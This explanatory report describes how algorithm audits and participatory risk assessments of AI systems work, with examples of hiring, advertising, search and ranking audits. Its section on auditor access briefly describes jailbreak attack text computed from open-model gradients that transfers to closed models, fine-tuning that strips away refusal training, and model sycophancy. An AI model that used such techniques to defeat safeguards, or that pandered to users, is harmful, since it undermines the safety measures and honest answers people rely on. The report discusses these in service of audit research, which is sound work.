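# Algorithm audits and participatory risk assessments of AI systems: what they can and cannot establish

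## What are algorithm audits and participatory risk assessments?

An algorithm audit is an independent assessment, for accountability, of whether an AI system or the organisation running it meets a stated expectation. The expectation may come from a law, a technical standard or the developer's own promises. For example, an audit might check whether a hiring tool selects men and women at similar rates, or whether a video site keeps gambling adverts away from children. In a participatory risk assessment, people affected by a system help to identify, describe or rank its possible harms. Tenants, for instance, might help assess software that screens rental applications.

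Algorithm audits and participatory risk assessments both respond to unequal knowledge about AI systems. *Auditing algorithms* (2022), from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum of four British regulators, says that a system's developer knows more about it than the deployer, who knows more than the regulator or the people it affects. The Forum uses "audit" for almost any assessment of an algorithm. Similarly, Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, found that the word had come to cover nearly every empirical study of an algorithm. The narrower definition is still worth keeping because, in the Forum's view, a test without an agreed standard provides advice but not assurance.

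### One system, two sets of questions

A hypothetical city pays housing benefit to 40,000 households and buys a model that scores each household's risk of fraud. Caseworkers investigate households with high scores and suspend their payments during the investigation.

An auditor starts with an expectation, in this case that the model should be no more likely to flag honest claimants from one group than from another. To test this, the auditor needs cases where the truth is known independently of the score. The city has such cases because caseworkers once investigated a random sample of 2,000 households, regardless of their scores, and found fraud in 100. Of the 400 honest lone parents in the sample, the model flags 24, or 6%. Of the 1,500 other honest households, it flags 30, or 2%. An honest lone parent is therefore three times as likely to lose payments for a while. Claimants could not have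 told the city about this disparity because they don't see each other's scores.

A participatory assessment starts with claimants, caseworkers and the local advice charity, who know what happens after a claimant is flagged. Payments stop for six weeks while rent is still due every month, and the letter gives no reason. A warehouse worker whose hours change weekly has stopped reporting the changes because friends believe that each report raises the score. None of this appears in the model's data, and all of it would continue even if the two flag rates were equal. The participants can also judge how bad a six-week stop is compared with the money lost to fraud, which the auditor cannot do alone. They might suspect that lone parents are flagged more often and point the auditor to the right comparison, but they could not supply the threefold figure.

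*Assembling Accountability* (2021), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes a "specification dilemma": a system can cause harm both when it fails to work as specified and when it works exactly as specified. In the report's example, facial recognition can lead to a wrongful arrest through a false match, but it can also frighten people away from a demonstration even if it is perfectly accurate. Error rates are relevant only to the risk of wrongful arrest.

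Benchmarks, certification and algorithmic impact assessments are easily confused with audits and participatory risk assessments. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which developers run mainly to compare models. An auditor may use one, but a high score on a vendor's benchmark would not show how the fraud model performs on the city's own claimants. Certification is an approved body's statement that a system or organisation meets a standard, and an audit may provide the evidence for it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes the version in the EU's AI Act, under which independent "notified bodies" examine certain high-risk systems before sale. An algorithmic impact assessment is a written review of a system's likely effects, usually prepared by its developer or user before deployment. When the developer writes it alone, it includes neither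 an independent test nor the knowledge of the people affected. The city's staff could honestly complete one for the fraud model without learning about the lone parents or the warehouse worker.

### Who audits, and what they can see

Audits differ in who does the work, and with that usually goes a difference in who sees the result.

| Type | Who does it | Who orders it | Who usually reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
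| Internal | The developer's own staff | The developer's managers | The same managers |
| Commissioned | A firm the developer hires | The developer, sometimes because a law or regulator requires it | The developer, and others where a law or contract gives them the right |
| Outside | Regulators, academics, journalists or campaigners with no contract with the developer | The auditors themselves, or a public authority | The public, or the authority |

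An internal audit is independent only in that its staff did not build the system they examine. Verma and colleagues credit such audits with improving products before release, but add that outsiders give them little credence, partly because companies rarely share the results. A commissioned audit may be meant mainly for someone other than whoever pays for it. When Britain's competition authority investigated Google's plans to change how its browser handles advertising data, Google offered to appoint a monitoring trustee who would check the company's internal processes against its commitments to the authority. Regulators with legal powers also conduct outside audits. The Australian competition regulator inspected the algorithms of the travel site Trivago and found that the ranking favoured hotels paying higher commissions over the cheapest rates.

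Audits also differ in what they examine. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum distinguishes governance, empirical and technical audits. In the invented city, a governance auditor would check whether the benefits office has a policy on when caseworkers may override a score, and whether they follow it. An empirical auditor would compare flag rates, as above. A technical auditor would inspect the code and training data, and might find that the model relies heavily on how often a household has moved. The Forum notes that empirical audits generally don't explain what caused a problem, and suggests that a regulator could use one as a first step before a slower and more expensive technical audit.

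What an auditor can do depends on their access to the system. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers fixed in training) and its activations (the values it computes on a given input). Grey-box access is partial, for instance showing the auditor the probabilities behind each answer but not the weights.

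### From housing tests to software

The method behind most black-box audits predates the software they examine. Vecchione and colleagues recount that in the 1940s and 1950s, American civic groups worked with researchers to measure racial discrimination. No statute forbade it at the time, so the groups had to rely on persuasion, and they needed facts to persuade people. In a "community self-survey", residents organised the study and collected the data themselves, with training from the researchers. Some groups later met the businesses they had audited to discuss the findings.

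The paired test became a tool of civil-rights enforcement in the 1970s, when the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large studies of landlords and estate agents. Two testers, matched on everything the researchers could control except race, approach the same landlord about a home. A single pair proves little, since the landlord may have let the home between the two visits, but a consistent difference in treatment over many pairs is hard to explain by anything but race. The test can still mislead, because two people always differ in ways nobody recorded, and testers who expect discrimination may behave in ways that provoke it.

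Researchers later replaced the testers with written applications, in what are called "correspondence studies". In the best-known one, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent four résumés in response to each of more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements, varying the names to signal a Black or a white applicant. The apparently Black applicants received fewer callbacks. This method let a few people run a very large experiment while tightly controlling what each employer saw.

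But the research also became narrower. A résumé study usually ends at the invitation to interview. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review by Quillian and colleagues of more than 100 hiring studies, of which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. Those 13 showed substantial further discrimination after the callback. The communities had also largely stopped taking part in the research. Partnerships with them took time and money, which universities did little to reward.

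In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) applied the method to internet platforms. Their first example was SABRE, the flight-reservation system that American Airlines built and then tuned to show its own flights first. US regulators responded in 1984 by making the ranking criteria available to anyone who asked. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for modern platforms, because the code is too complicated to interpret by reading and a program may discriminate only in combination with particular data. They argued that it would be better to vary the inputs and observe the outputs, as housing testers did. Their five proposed designs still included reading the code, along with surveying users, collecting pages automatically, running artificial accounts, and recruiting people to act as testers.

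Applying audits to algorithms changed their target. Housing researchers wanted to know how common discrimination was among a city's landlords, and weren't much interested in any single landlord. But one search engine may hold nearly all of a national market, so auditing search in practice means auditing one company. Sandvig and colleagues expected such companies to fight back, and compared the work to investigative reporting or a prosecutor's inquiry.

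### From environmental review to the ladder of participation

Participatory assessment of AI comes mainly from a different source, planning and environmental law. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), in its guide *National Environmental Policy Act*, calls the Act, signed into law on 1 January 1970, the first federal statute to use impact statements. Before a major action that would significantly affect the environment, a federal agency must write a detailed statement of the effects and the alternatives, seek comments from other affected agencies, and publish the statement and the comments.

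Data & Society treats environmental impact assessment as one model for assessing algorithms, and gives an example. In 2014 the oil company Anadarko wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on public land in Wyoming. It hired consultants, who surveyed the soil, water, wildlife and archaeology and compared the plan with a smaller one and with no drilling. The Bureau of Land Management published the results and invited public comment before deciding on the permit. Anadarko paid for the study, but it was read by the Bureau, which could refuse the permit, and was available to anyone who opposed the wells.

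The Act requires an agency to consider the environmental effects of a project but leaves it free to go ahead, a limit that matters for laws modelled on it. The Supreme Court held in 1980 that the Act does not require agencies to favour the environment, and, according to *NEPA Without CEQ* (2026), a law-journal article, confirmed in May 2025 that it is "purely procedural". No challenge to the substance of an agency's decision has ever succeeded under the Act. However, ACUS records that agencies have frequently lost lawsuits over missing or inadequate statements, and that courts then halted the projects until the paperwork was in order. The statute remains, but in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) the Council on Environmental Quality made final the repeal of its own detailed regulations under it from 8 January 2026.

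Officials can invite comments without sharing the decision. The classic account of this difference, Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), is about six months older than the Act. Arnstein had advised the federal government on citizen participation in Model Cities, a programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. Her paper ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the outcome. She called the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, non-participation because officials use them to "educate" or "cure" people. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are tokenism, in which citizens may hear, speak and advise but officials decide. The top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give citizens a share in the decision or the whole of it. Arnstein admitted that the ladder was a simplification and that real life might have 150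 rungs.

Her examples show why consultation is hard to judge from the outside. Surveys paid for with anti-poverty funds "documented" that poor mothers wanted small playgrounds above all. Most of the mothers answered without knowing what else was on offer, and Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known free health insurance was possible. In Denver, planners assumed that residents who bought from overpriced local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Both were consultations, but only the one in Denver changed the plan. A workshop on the invented fraud model, with notes going to the benefits office, would be on the same rung. A claimants' panel with a majority vote on whether to switch the model on would be on a much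 higher one.

### What accountability adds

Audits and assessments are both meant to make someone answer for a system. Writers on algorithms now commonly use the definition of accountability in Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend what it has done, the forum can question it and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist, and the consequences can range from a fine to public disgrace. Consequences need not follow in every case, but Bovens holds that unless they are possible, the actor is merely providing information.

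In the invented city, the actor is the benefits office, and the forum might be a committee of the city council. The audit gives the committee two numbers, 6% and 2%. The committee still has to summon the head of the office, ask why nobody tested the model before buying it, decide whether the answer is good enough, and have some power over the office, such as control of its budget. Without the committee, the audit is only a document. Bovens excludes transparency from his definition for this reason, since publishing something does not oblige any particular body to scrutinise it. He also excludes participation, because it gives people a say before a decision but lacks the justification, judgement and consequences that come afterwards. The claimants' workshop therefore also supplies information, of a kind the committee could not get elsewhere.

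Auditors do judge when they report that a system passed or failed, and Bovens counts public audit offices as forums, though they usually cannot enforce their recommendations. But the bodies an audit office examines have a duty to answer its questions, and parliament can put pressure on the minister. A university team running artificial accounts can rely on neither, and its verdict is evidence for someone else to use.

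Audits that companies undertake by choice are more disputed. Data & Society argues that voluntary commitments to auditing are not accountability, because the audited organisation also decides what to do about the findings. Bovens is less strict, allowing an actor to impose the obligation on itself and giving voluntary audits as an example. The two positions still overlap. A company that volunteers for an audit would satisfy Bovens if it gave the report to a body able to question and penalise it, but would satisfy neither Bovens nor Data & Society if it kept the report to itself.

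The case for either tool then depends on whether it finds the truth about a system, whether someone acts on the findings, and whether the system improves as a result. Success in one does not guarantee success in the next. In the city, the finding of a threefold gap relies on a single old sample, and the claimants who came to the workshop may differ from those who stayed at home. Whether anyone acts on the findings depends on the committee. People consulted by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum said that too little sometimes happens after an audit, particularly because those harmed have no route to redress.

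Improvement is the claim that audit practice does least to support. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, treats better future behaviour as the purpose of accountability, and judgement and sanctions as means to it. He compared his model of accountability with seven audit stages that Ojewale and colleagues had proposed after reviewing 435 auditing tools. The stages run from discovering harms to publicising results, and none of them covers changing the system. Changing the system would not guarantee improvement either. If the city deleted household size from the model, the gap could remain because lone parents also move house more often. The city could also close the gap just by flagging more honest households of every other kind.

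## How do auditors test a system from the outside?

The auditor of the invented city's fraud model could use the caseworkers' random sample, but outside auditors rarely have such records. They usually have to create evidence by sending inputs to the system, or gather partial evidence from users or documents. Most outside audits use one of five designs.

| Design | What the auditor varies | What stays fixed | What the auditor measures | What stays hidden |
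|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired inputs | One attribute, such as the name on a job application | The rest of the input | The change in the output | Effects of anything the auditor left alone |
| Scraping | The searches or pages requested | Location, device and browsing history | What the system returns | What people with a history see, and how often they make such requests |
| Sock puppets | The profile of an artificial account | Time, place and the rest of the account's script | What the platform shows each account | How the platform treats people with longer, messier histories |
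| Data donation | Nothing; the auditor compares people or periods | Little, unless the same people appear in both periods | What happened to real users | People who didn't donate, and anything missing from the company's records |
| Reading code | Nothing | One published version | Which rules and inputs exist | Unpublished models and settings, and effects on users |

The designs overlap. A scraper can send paired inputs, and two matched sock puppets are a paired test whose input is a whole account.

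### Changing one detail

A paired test of software follows the method of the old résumé experiments, but auditors can submit the same application repeatedly under different names. A language model can rate each copy without any record of the others, whereas an employer who received eight copies would notice.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used a public records request to obtain 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview. They gave a language model the job description, the résumé and a transcript of the interview, and had it rate each candidate from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). As far as the researchers knew, the district used no such tool, but they were testing a process that an employer could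 easily build.

They first compared the ratings of the real applicants using the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Under the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a ratio of 80% or less is a warning sign. The result depended on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 5, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White applicants, though the estimates were imprecise. With a pass mark of 4, White applicants did better, and at 3 there was almost no difference. Even a precise ratio would not have shown whether the model was biased or the groups differed in their qualifications.

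To separate those explanations, the researchers made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders. They changed the name, title and pronouns, and removed clues such as a mention of a husband. They also randomly assigned each version one of three similar Texas universities, since a women's college would have contradicted a man's name. The work history and the substance of the interview stayed the same. As a check, they asked the models to state each candidate's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time.

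All eight models tended to rate women above men, and most rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates above White ones. The gaps were small. Gaebler and colleagues plot them on a scale from −0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings spread). The pattern held when the researchers reworded the instructions, left out the interviews, or replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, but they ran these checks only on GPT-3.5.

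Another paired test found the opposite. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked language models for advice about a named person, varying the name among 40 that strongly suggest a race and gender. The advice was systematically worse for names associated with women and racial minorities, and worst for those associated with Black women. Both results can hold because the tasks were different, but neither would justify a general statement that language models favour or disfavour a group, and developers have since replaced the models in both studies.

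A paired test can also miss discrimination completely. If a hiring tool deletes names and pronouns before rating anyone, swapping names makes no difference and the tool passes. It could still give lower ratings to people whose jobs or phrasing are more common in one group. When Gaebler and colleagues removed the obvious clues to race and gender from the Texas applications, both remained fairly easy to predict from the remaining text, and the impact ratios hardly changed.

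### How many cases a test needs

An audit of too few cases will probably find no significant difference even when a large one exists. Auditors can calculate in advance how many cases they need. Suppose a tool selects 50% of one group and 40% of another, for an impact ratio of 0.8, exactly at the threshold of the four-fifths rule. The auditor will draw a separate random sample from each group.

Two conventions set the standard of proof. Testing at the 5% level means accepting a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none, and it contributes the figure 1.96. Having 80% power means that four out of five such audits would detect the gap if it were real, and it contributes 0.84. Both figures are distances along the bell curve. The random variation in a yes-or-no outcome is the selection rate multiplied by the rejection rate, so it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for one group and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for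 the other. The number of cases per group is then:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.1² = 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01 ≈ 384

Halving the gap between the two groups' rates roughly quadruples the number of cases needed, because the gap is squared in the denominator. For rates of 50% and 45%, the auditor needs 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.05² ≈ 1,560 cases per group. For rates of 50% and 47.5%, the auditor needs about 6,260 per group.

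The ratios in Texas are imprecise because the groups were small. Of the 801 applicants, roughly 80 (about 10%) were Hispanic and 310 (39%) were White. With groups of that size, an auditor would miss a real ten-point gap more than six times out of ten.

Pairing can sharply reduce the number of applications needed, because each application serves as its own comparison. If the auditor submits every application under two names, the tool might select 38% under both names, 12% only under the first and 2% only under the second. The selection rates are again 50% and 40%, but the variance now comes only from the 14% of applications where the name changed the decision, and it is 0.14 − 0.1² = 0.13. The auditor needs 7.84 × 0.13 / 0.01 ≈ 102 applications, each submitted twice, instead of 768 different ones. The reduction is smaller if the tool often favours the first name on some applications and the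 second on others.

Extra copies of an application don't count as extra applicants. The Texas experiment produced 6,408 applications from 801 originals, and the researchers grouped the eight versions of each application when they calculated their margins of error.

### Collecting outputs in bulk

In a scraping audit, a program makes many requests and saves the responses. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) used this method in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* to study the machine-written summaries that Google places above some search results. Over 40 days from 13 March 2026, they sent Google 55,393 trending searches on 19 topics. Every search came from Northern Virginia and used a browser with no stored history, so that earlier searches could not influence later ones.

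Google returned an AI Overview for 13.7% of the searches. The researchers split the overviews into 98,020 claims and used a language model to compare each claim with the pages that the overview cited. They classed 11.0% of the claims as unsupported. The cited text didn't contain the information for 7.0% of all claims and contradicted another 2.7%, while the sources conflicted with one another on 1.4%. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's classifications and agreed with 98.

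The checking was good, but the program skipped social media pages, including YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, which together accounted for about 13% of all citations. Some "unsupported" claims may therefore have had support on a page the program didn't open. A supported claim can also be false if the cited page is wrong.

The choice of searches matters even more. More than half of the trending searches were about sport. Google showed an overview for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions but only 9.5% of the others. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used questions from HealthBench, a benchmark for medical AI, and Google returned overviews for 3,481 of 3,610, or 96%. Timing may explain some of the difference from 13.7%, but full health questions are also very different from trending searches such as the names of football teams. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often ordinary users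 see an overview. To estimate that, an auditor would need data on what people search for, which Google has.

Scrapers can also record things that no user sees. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) covered 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care, made without logging in and from five locations to check that the results didn't depend on location. Some result pages had an overview in their code that Google had hidden from view. A program that only looked for the text would have counted these overviews as shown.

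### Running artificial accounts

Bodo, Helberger and colleagues (2017), in *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis*, pointed out that personalised feeds are unique and private, so people cannot tell from their own feed what their neighbours see. Because these feeds depend on a user's history, a browser without one is little use for auditing them. In a sock-puppet audit, the auditor gives artificial accounts a history and watches how the feed responds.

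Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, used the method to check whether TikTok targets advertising at minors, which EU law restricts. They created pairs of accounts, one with a stated age of 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. The accounts in each pair had the same gender and interest, and both appeared to be in Germany. The researchers kept the age gap small so that any difference would reflect legal status more than generational tastes.

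Each account spent a day searching for videos on its topic, watching the relevant ones to the end, liking them and bookmarking them. Then, for ten days in December 2025, the two accounts in each pair scrolled through their feeds simultaneously for an hour a day, engaging with videos on their topic and skipping the rest. The researchers dropped a fourth pair, for politics, because their software labelled its videos unreliably. The remaining six accounts, for beauty, fitness and gaming, received 7,095 videos.

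A vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, classed 1,346 of these as advertising. It separated formal adverts, which advertisers pay TikTok to show, from promotional posts by brands and influencers, most of which carried no label. Two human checkers reviewed a sample of 113 videos and agreed with the model's category about 90% of the time.

To measure targeting, the researchers took the share of an account's adverts that matched its interest and subtracted the share on the same topic among adverts shown to accounts of the same age with other interests. The difference is the "profiling effect". For the minor interested in beauty, 136 of 148 promotional posts (91.9%) were about beauty, compared with 5 of 89 (5.6%) for the other two minors, which gives a profiling effect of 86.3 percentage points. The effect was between 84 and 93 points for the three minors, but only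 10 to 16 points for formal adverts shown to adults, where the law allows profiling.

Gaps of more than 80 points are far too large for a 10% labelling error to explain. The evidence on formal adverts is much thinner. Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok complied with the ban on profiling minors, but the three minors' accounts received only 28 formal adverts between them: 21 for beauty, 7 for gaming and none for fitness. Three of the seven gaming adverts matched the account's interest, and the researchers say that number is too small to interpret. The data are better evidence that TikTok showed these accounts few formal adverts than that it didn't target them.

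Adverts shown to the same account are also not independent tests, because what a feed shows on Monday affects what it shows on Tuesday. In the beauty example, all 148 posts went to one account. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number from each account and ρ is the correlation between them. If ten accounts each receive 40 adverts and the correlation is 0.05, the 400 adverts provide about as much information as 400 / 2.95 ≈ 136 independent ones. With only one account in each condition, the auditor can't estimate how much two identical accounts would differ. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), another audit of advertising on TikTok, addressed this by running two identical accounts for every setting. Still, Solarova and colleagues found much the same effect for three unrelated interests, which makes a fluke unlikely.

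It is harder to know whether real teenagers get the same treatment. The artificial accounts were new and used TikTok through a desktop browser, and their only sign of age was a date of birth. Each followed one interest with total consistency, whereas real teenagers have several. An account that likes every beauty video and skips everything else sends an unusually clear signal, so the effect of 86 points may be close to a maximum. But a platform may learn more about real teenagers over months than it can in eleven days, which could make the effect larger. The audit establishes how TikTok's feed responded to a particular kind of behaviour, but not how many young people behave like that.

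Auditors of Meta's advertising have turned the design around by running paired adverts and recording who receives each one.

### Using records from real users

Data donation avoids artificial behaviour because the users are real. It can also reach systems that no sock puppet could enter, such as one that pays people to drive passengers. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used it to study Uber in Britain. Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. In early 2023 it began introducing "dynamic pricing", under which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately. Drivers could no longer see what the passenger had paid.

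British data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds on them. With help from Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit for gig workers, 258 drivers used this right and donated their data, which covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The drivers also helped choose what to measure.

Uber had said that its average share remained stable, and the records confirmed that the mean was still 25%. But the median had risen to 29%, and on some trips Uber took more than half. Its share was largest on expensive trips and could be negative on cheap ones, where the fare didn't cover the driver's pay. As a result, the amount Uber kept per hour a driver spent on trips, after paying the driver but before other costs, rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. Drivers could not have seen this increase from the average share alone.

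The researchers also followed 114 drivers who had worked throughout the year before and the year after the change. Their average hourly pay, including time spent waiting for a job, fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Hourly pay fell for 93 of them and rose for 21. Because the drivers were the same in both years, new drivers can't have pulled the average down, but changes in passenger demand, traffic or the number of competing drivers could have. Binns and colleagues say that they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay.

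Volunteers may also be unrepresentative. Among Britain's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers, those with a grievance may be more likely to request their data. The donors were similar to other drivers in gender and slightly younger, but nobody can check whether they were equally satisfied. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) handled a similar problem by reweighting its donors to resemble the population. Reweighting corrects for characteristics the researchers recorded, such as age, but can do little to correct for unrecorded ones.

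The company still decides what the records contain. In February 2022, the field in Uber's records that had held the passenger's fare began to hold something else, and it did not hold the fare again until dynamic pricing arrived. Binns and colleagues therefore have no figures on Uber's share for the year just before dynamic pricing. In the Facebook study, donors supplied the pages and groups they followed, which shows what could have appeared in their feeds but not what Facebook chose to put there.

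Records from real users also mix the system's effects with those of the users' own choices. People who follow angry accounts will see angry posts under almost any ranking. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which examined what users saw on Twitter, therefore presents its results as a description, not as a test of what the algorithm caused. Sock puppets are better for testing what the algorithm causes, because the auditor controls how the accounts behave.

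### Reading published code

Auditors rarely get to read a system's code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which had inspected source code. In November 2026 they reported an audit of the code that X, formerly Twitter, has published for its "For You" feed.

The release has about 615,000 lines, too many to read in full, so Bekavac and Mayer started with the finished feed and worked backwards. They traced each decision to the component that made it, then to the data that component used. Each trace ended either inside the release or at something missing from it. They also checked whether the current feed actually used each piece of code. Without this check, they would have reported 36 missing settings that belonged to code left over from 2023.

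The code makes the general method of ranking clear. X gathers about 1,700 posts, and a model predicts the probability that the user will like each one, reply to it, share it and so on, for 15 kinds of response. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight for a like × probability of a like) + (weight for a reply × probability of a reply) + …

Other rules then adjust the score. By default, X multiplies it by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the author and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply, so a post that meets both conditions keeps about 56% of its original score.

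But the release doesn't include the model that predicts the probabilities, and all 30 ranking weights default to 0.0, which would give every post a base score of zero. X loads the real weights from somewhere else when the system runs. These weights could greatly affect the ranking. In a document released in 2023, a reply had 27 times the weight of a like.

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 such dead ends, where code in use depends on something X did not publish. Because of them, an auditor can't tell which kinds of behaviour the feed rewards. An auditor also can't assess the labels that Grok, X's language model, can attach to posts. The code contains filters that remove posts Grok has marked as spam, but it doesn't define spam or provide a way to count mistakes.

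The third question the gaps leave open is whether paying for a blue checkmark buys a larger audience. It did in the 2023 code, where X multiplied the scores of paying authors by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Those multipliers no longer operate in the 2025 code, but the ranking model still receives the author's checkmark status. Without the model, nobody outside X can say whether that status raises a post's score, lowers it or has no effect.

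Even if X published its complete code, outsiders couldn't confirm that X runs it. Bekavac and Mayer examined the version from September 2025 and did not analyse the rewritten system that X published in January 2026. They suggest reading the code to find where an effect might arise and using artificial accounts, known as sock puppets, to test whether it does.

### From a gap to its cause

A paired test can establish that changing a name changed a rating, but not why. In the journal version of the hiring study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler and colleagues call the cause unclear. They suspect post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from text, and think attempts to remove bias may have overshot. Their experiment changed only the inputs, so it could not test this idea. The cause matters for fixing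 the gaps. Telling GPT-3.5 to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, for example, did not remove them.

A difference between real groups has even more possible explanations. Suppose a tool selects 50% of the men and 40% of the women who apply for warehouse jobs. It might penalise gaps in employment, which are more common among women who have raised children. Or it might favour applicants with a forklift licence, which fewer of the women hold. The impact ratio is 0.8 in both cases, but what the employer would need to change depends on the cause.

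The ratio alone can't establish whether an employer broke the law. Under American employment law, a selection rule that disadvantages one group can be lawful if it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Investigators use the four-fifths rule to decide where to look, and a ratio above 0.8 doesn't guarantee that an employer has complied with the law. Treating a person worse because of race or sex is a separate wrong, and a paired test provides more direct evidence of it, but the test in Texas involved no employer's decision and no rejected candidate. In the warehouse, the forklift licence might justify the gap if the job involves driving a forklift, but an auditor who sees only the tool's inputs and outputs may be unable to find out whether it does.

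## How much access does an auditor need, and what do developers grant?

The employer's records or a conversation with a manager would settle whether the warehouse job involves driving a forklift. The access an auditor should ask for depends on the question, as these examples from the invented city's fraud model show.

| What the auditor asks for | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Queries | Does a household's result change if only the number of adults changes? |
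| Scores or probabilities | How close was a flagged household to the threshold? |
| Internals, such as weights and activations | Does the model work out who is a lone parent from other details? |
| Training data | Did the past investigations that the model learned from concentrate on lone parents? |
| Outcomes for individuals | Which of the flagged households had committed fraud? |
| Documents | What did the vendor's own tests find before the sale? |
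| Logs | What score did this household have on the day its payments stopped? |
| Staff interviews | Why do caseworkers rarely override a score? |
| Time and computing power | How rare a failure could the audit detect? |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "outside-the-box access" for access to information about how a developer built and uses a system, such as training data, documents and internal test results. A developer could give an auditor access to a model's weights and still withhold all of this information.

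### The argument that queries are not enough

When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, every publicly known outside audit of a leading AI model had been black-box. They argue that such an audit can prove that a failure exists but can't prove that none does. If an auditor draws 10,000 prompts at random from ordinary use and gets no dangerous answers, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A model that answers a million such prompts a day could still give almost 300 dangerous answers a day, and that estimate doesn't cover people who deliberately look for prompts that produce them.

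White-box access makes the search for failures less dependent on luck. An auditor can use a model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would shift the output, to work towards a failure step by step. Researchers created some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing attack text this way on open models, whose internals they could see, and then found that it also worked on the closed ones. Such text often looks like gibberish, so a person typing prompts would be unlikely to find it. These attacks suggest that outside auditors can get part of the benefit of white-box access from a similar open model.

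An auditor who can fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on new examples, can test whether a dangerous ability is gone or only hidden. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers have almost entirely undone that training by fine-tuning models on a small number of harmful examples. A refusal in a black-box test is therefore weak evidence of what the model would do if someone stole its weights or the developer let customers fine-tune it.

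Casper and colleagues also think a model's internals could provide evidence that a problem is absent. Their example is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to the user. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations in which the model did or didn't pander to conservatives and liberals. A white-box auditor could train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier failed, the model would probably not be adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

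Some problems lie outside the model. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked. They could hardly have found it by querying a finished model.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, are more favourable to black-box access and call it the necessary minimum. Queries show how the system behaves in practice, work on any kind of model, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. The two papers are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. But Casper and colleagues mostly survey techniques, and a survey can't measure how much each further level of access improves an audit.

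### Three simulated audits

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, ran experiments to measure how much access an auditor needs. In place of a human auditor, they used a "probe", a small neural network trained to do one audit task. They worked with models for which they already knew the right answer, trained the probe with fixed amounts of access, data and compute, and scored it on cases it had not seen. They repeated this for every combination of these resources.

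The lowest level of access included only the model's final answer. The next level added the probabilities or raw score behind that answer, and further levels added hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output, starting from the output end. The researchers measured data by the number of queries or replies, and compute by the size of the probe. They then drew lines connecting the combinations of access, data and compute that performed equally well, like contour lines on a map. Where a line connects high access and few queries with low access and many queries, an auditor can use more queries to make up for less access, or the reverse.

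The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers to have gaps of different sizes. More queries cut the probe's average error by 0.04 to 0.10 (0.10 is ten percentage points) as long as the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the classifiers' internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs contain everything the auditor needs.

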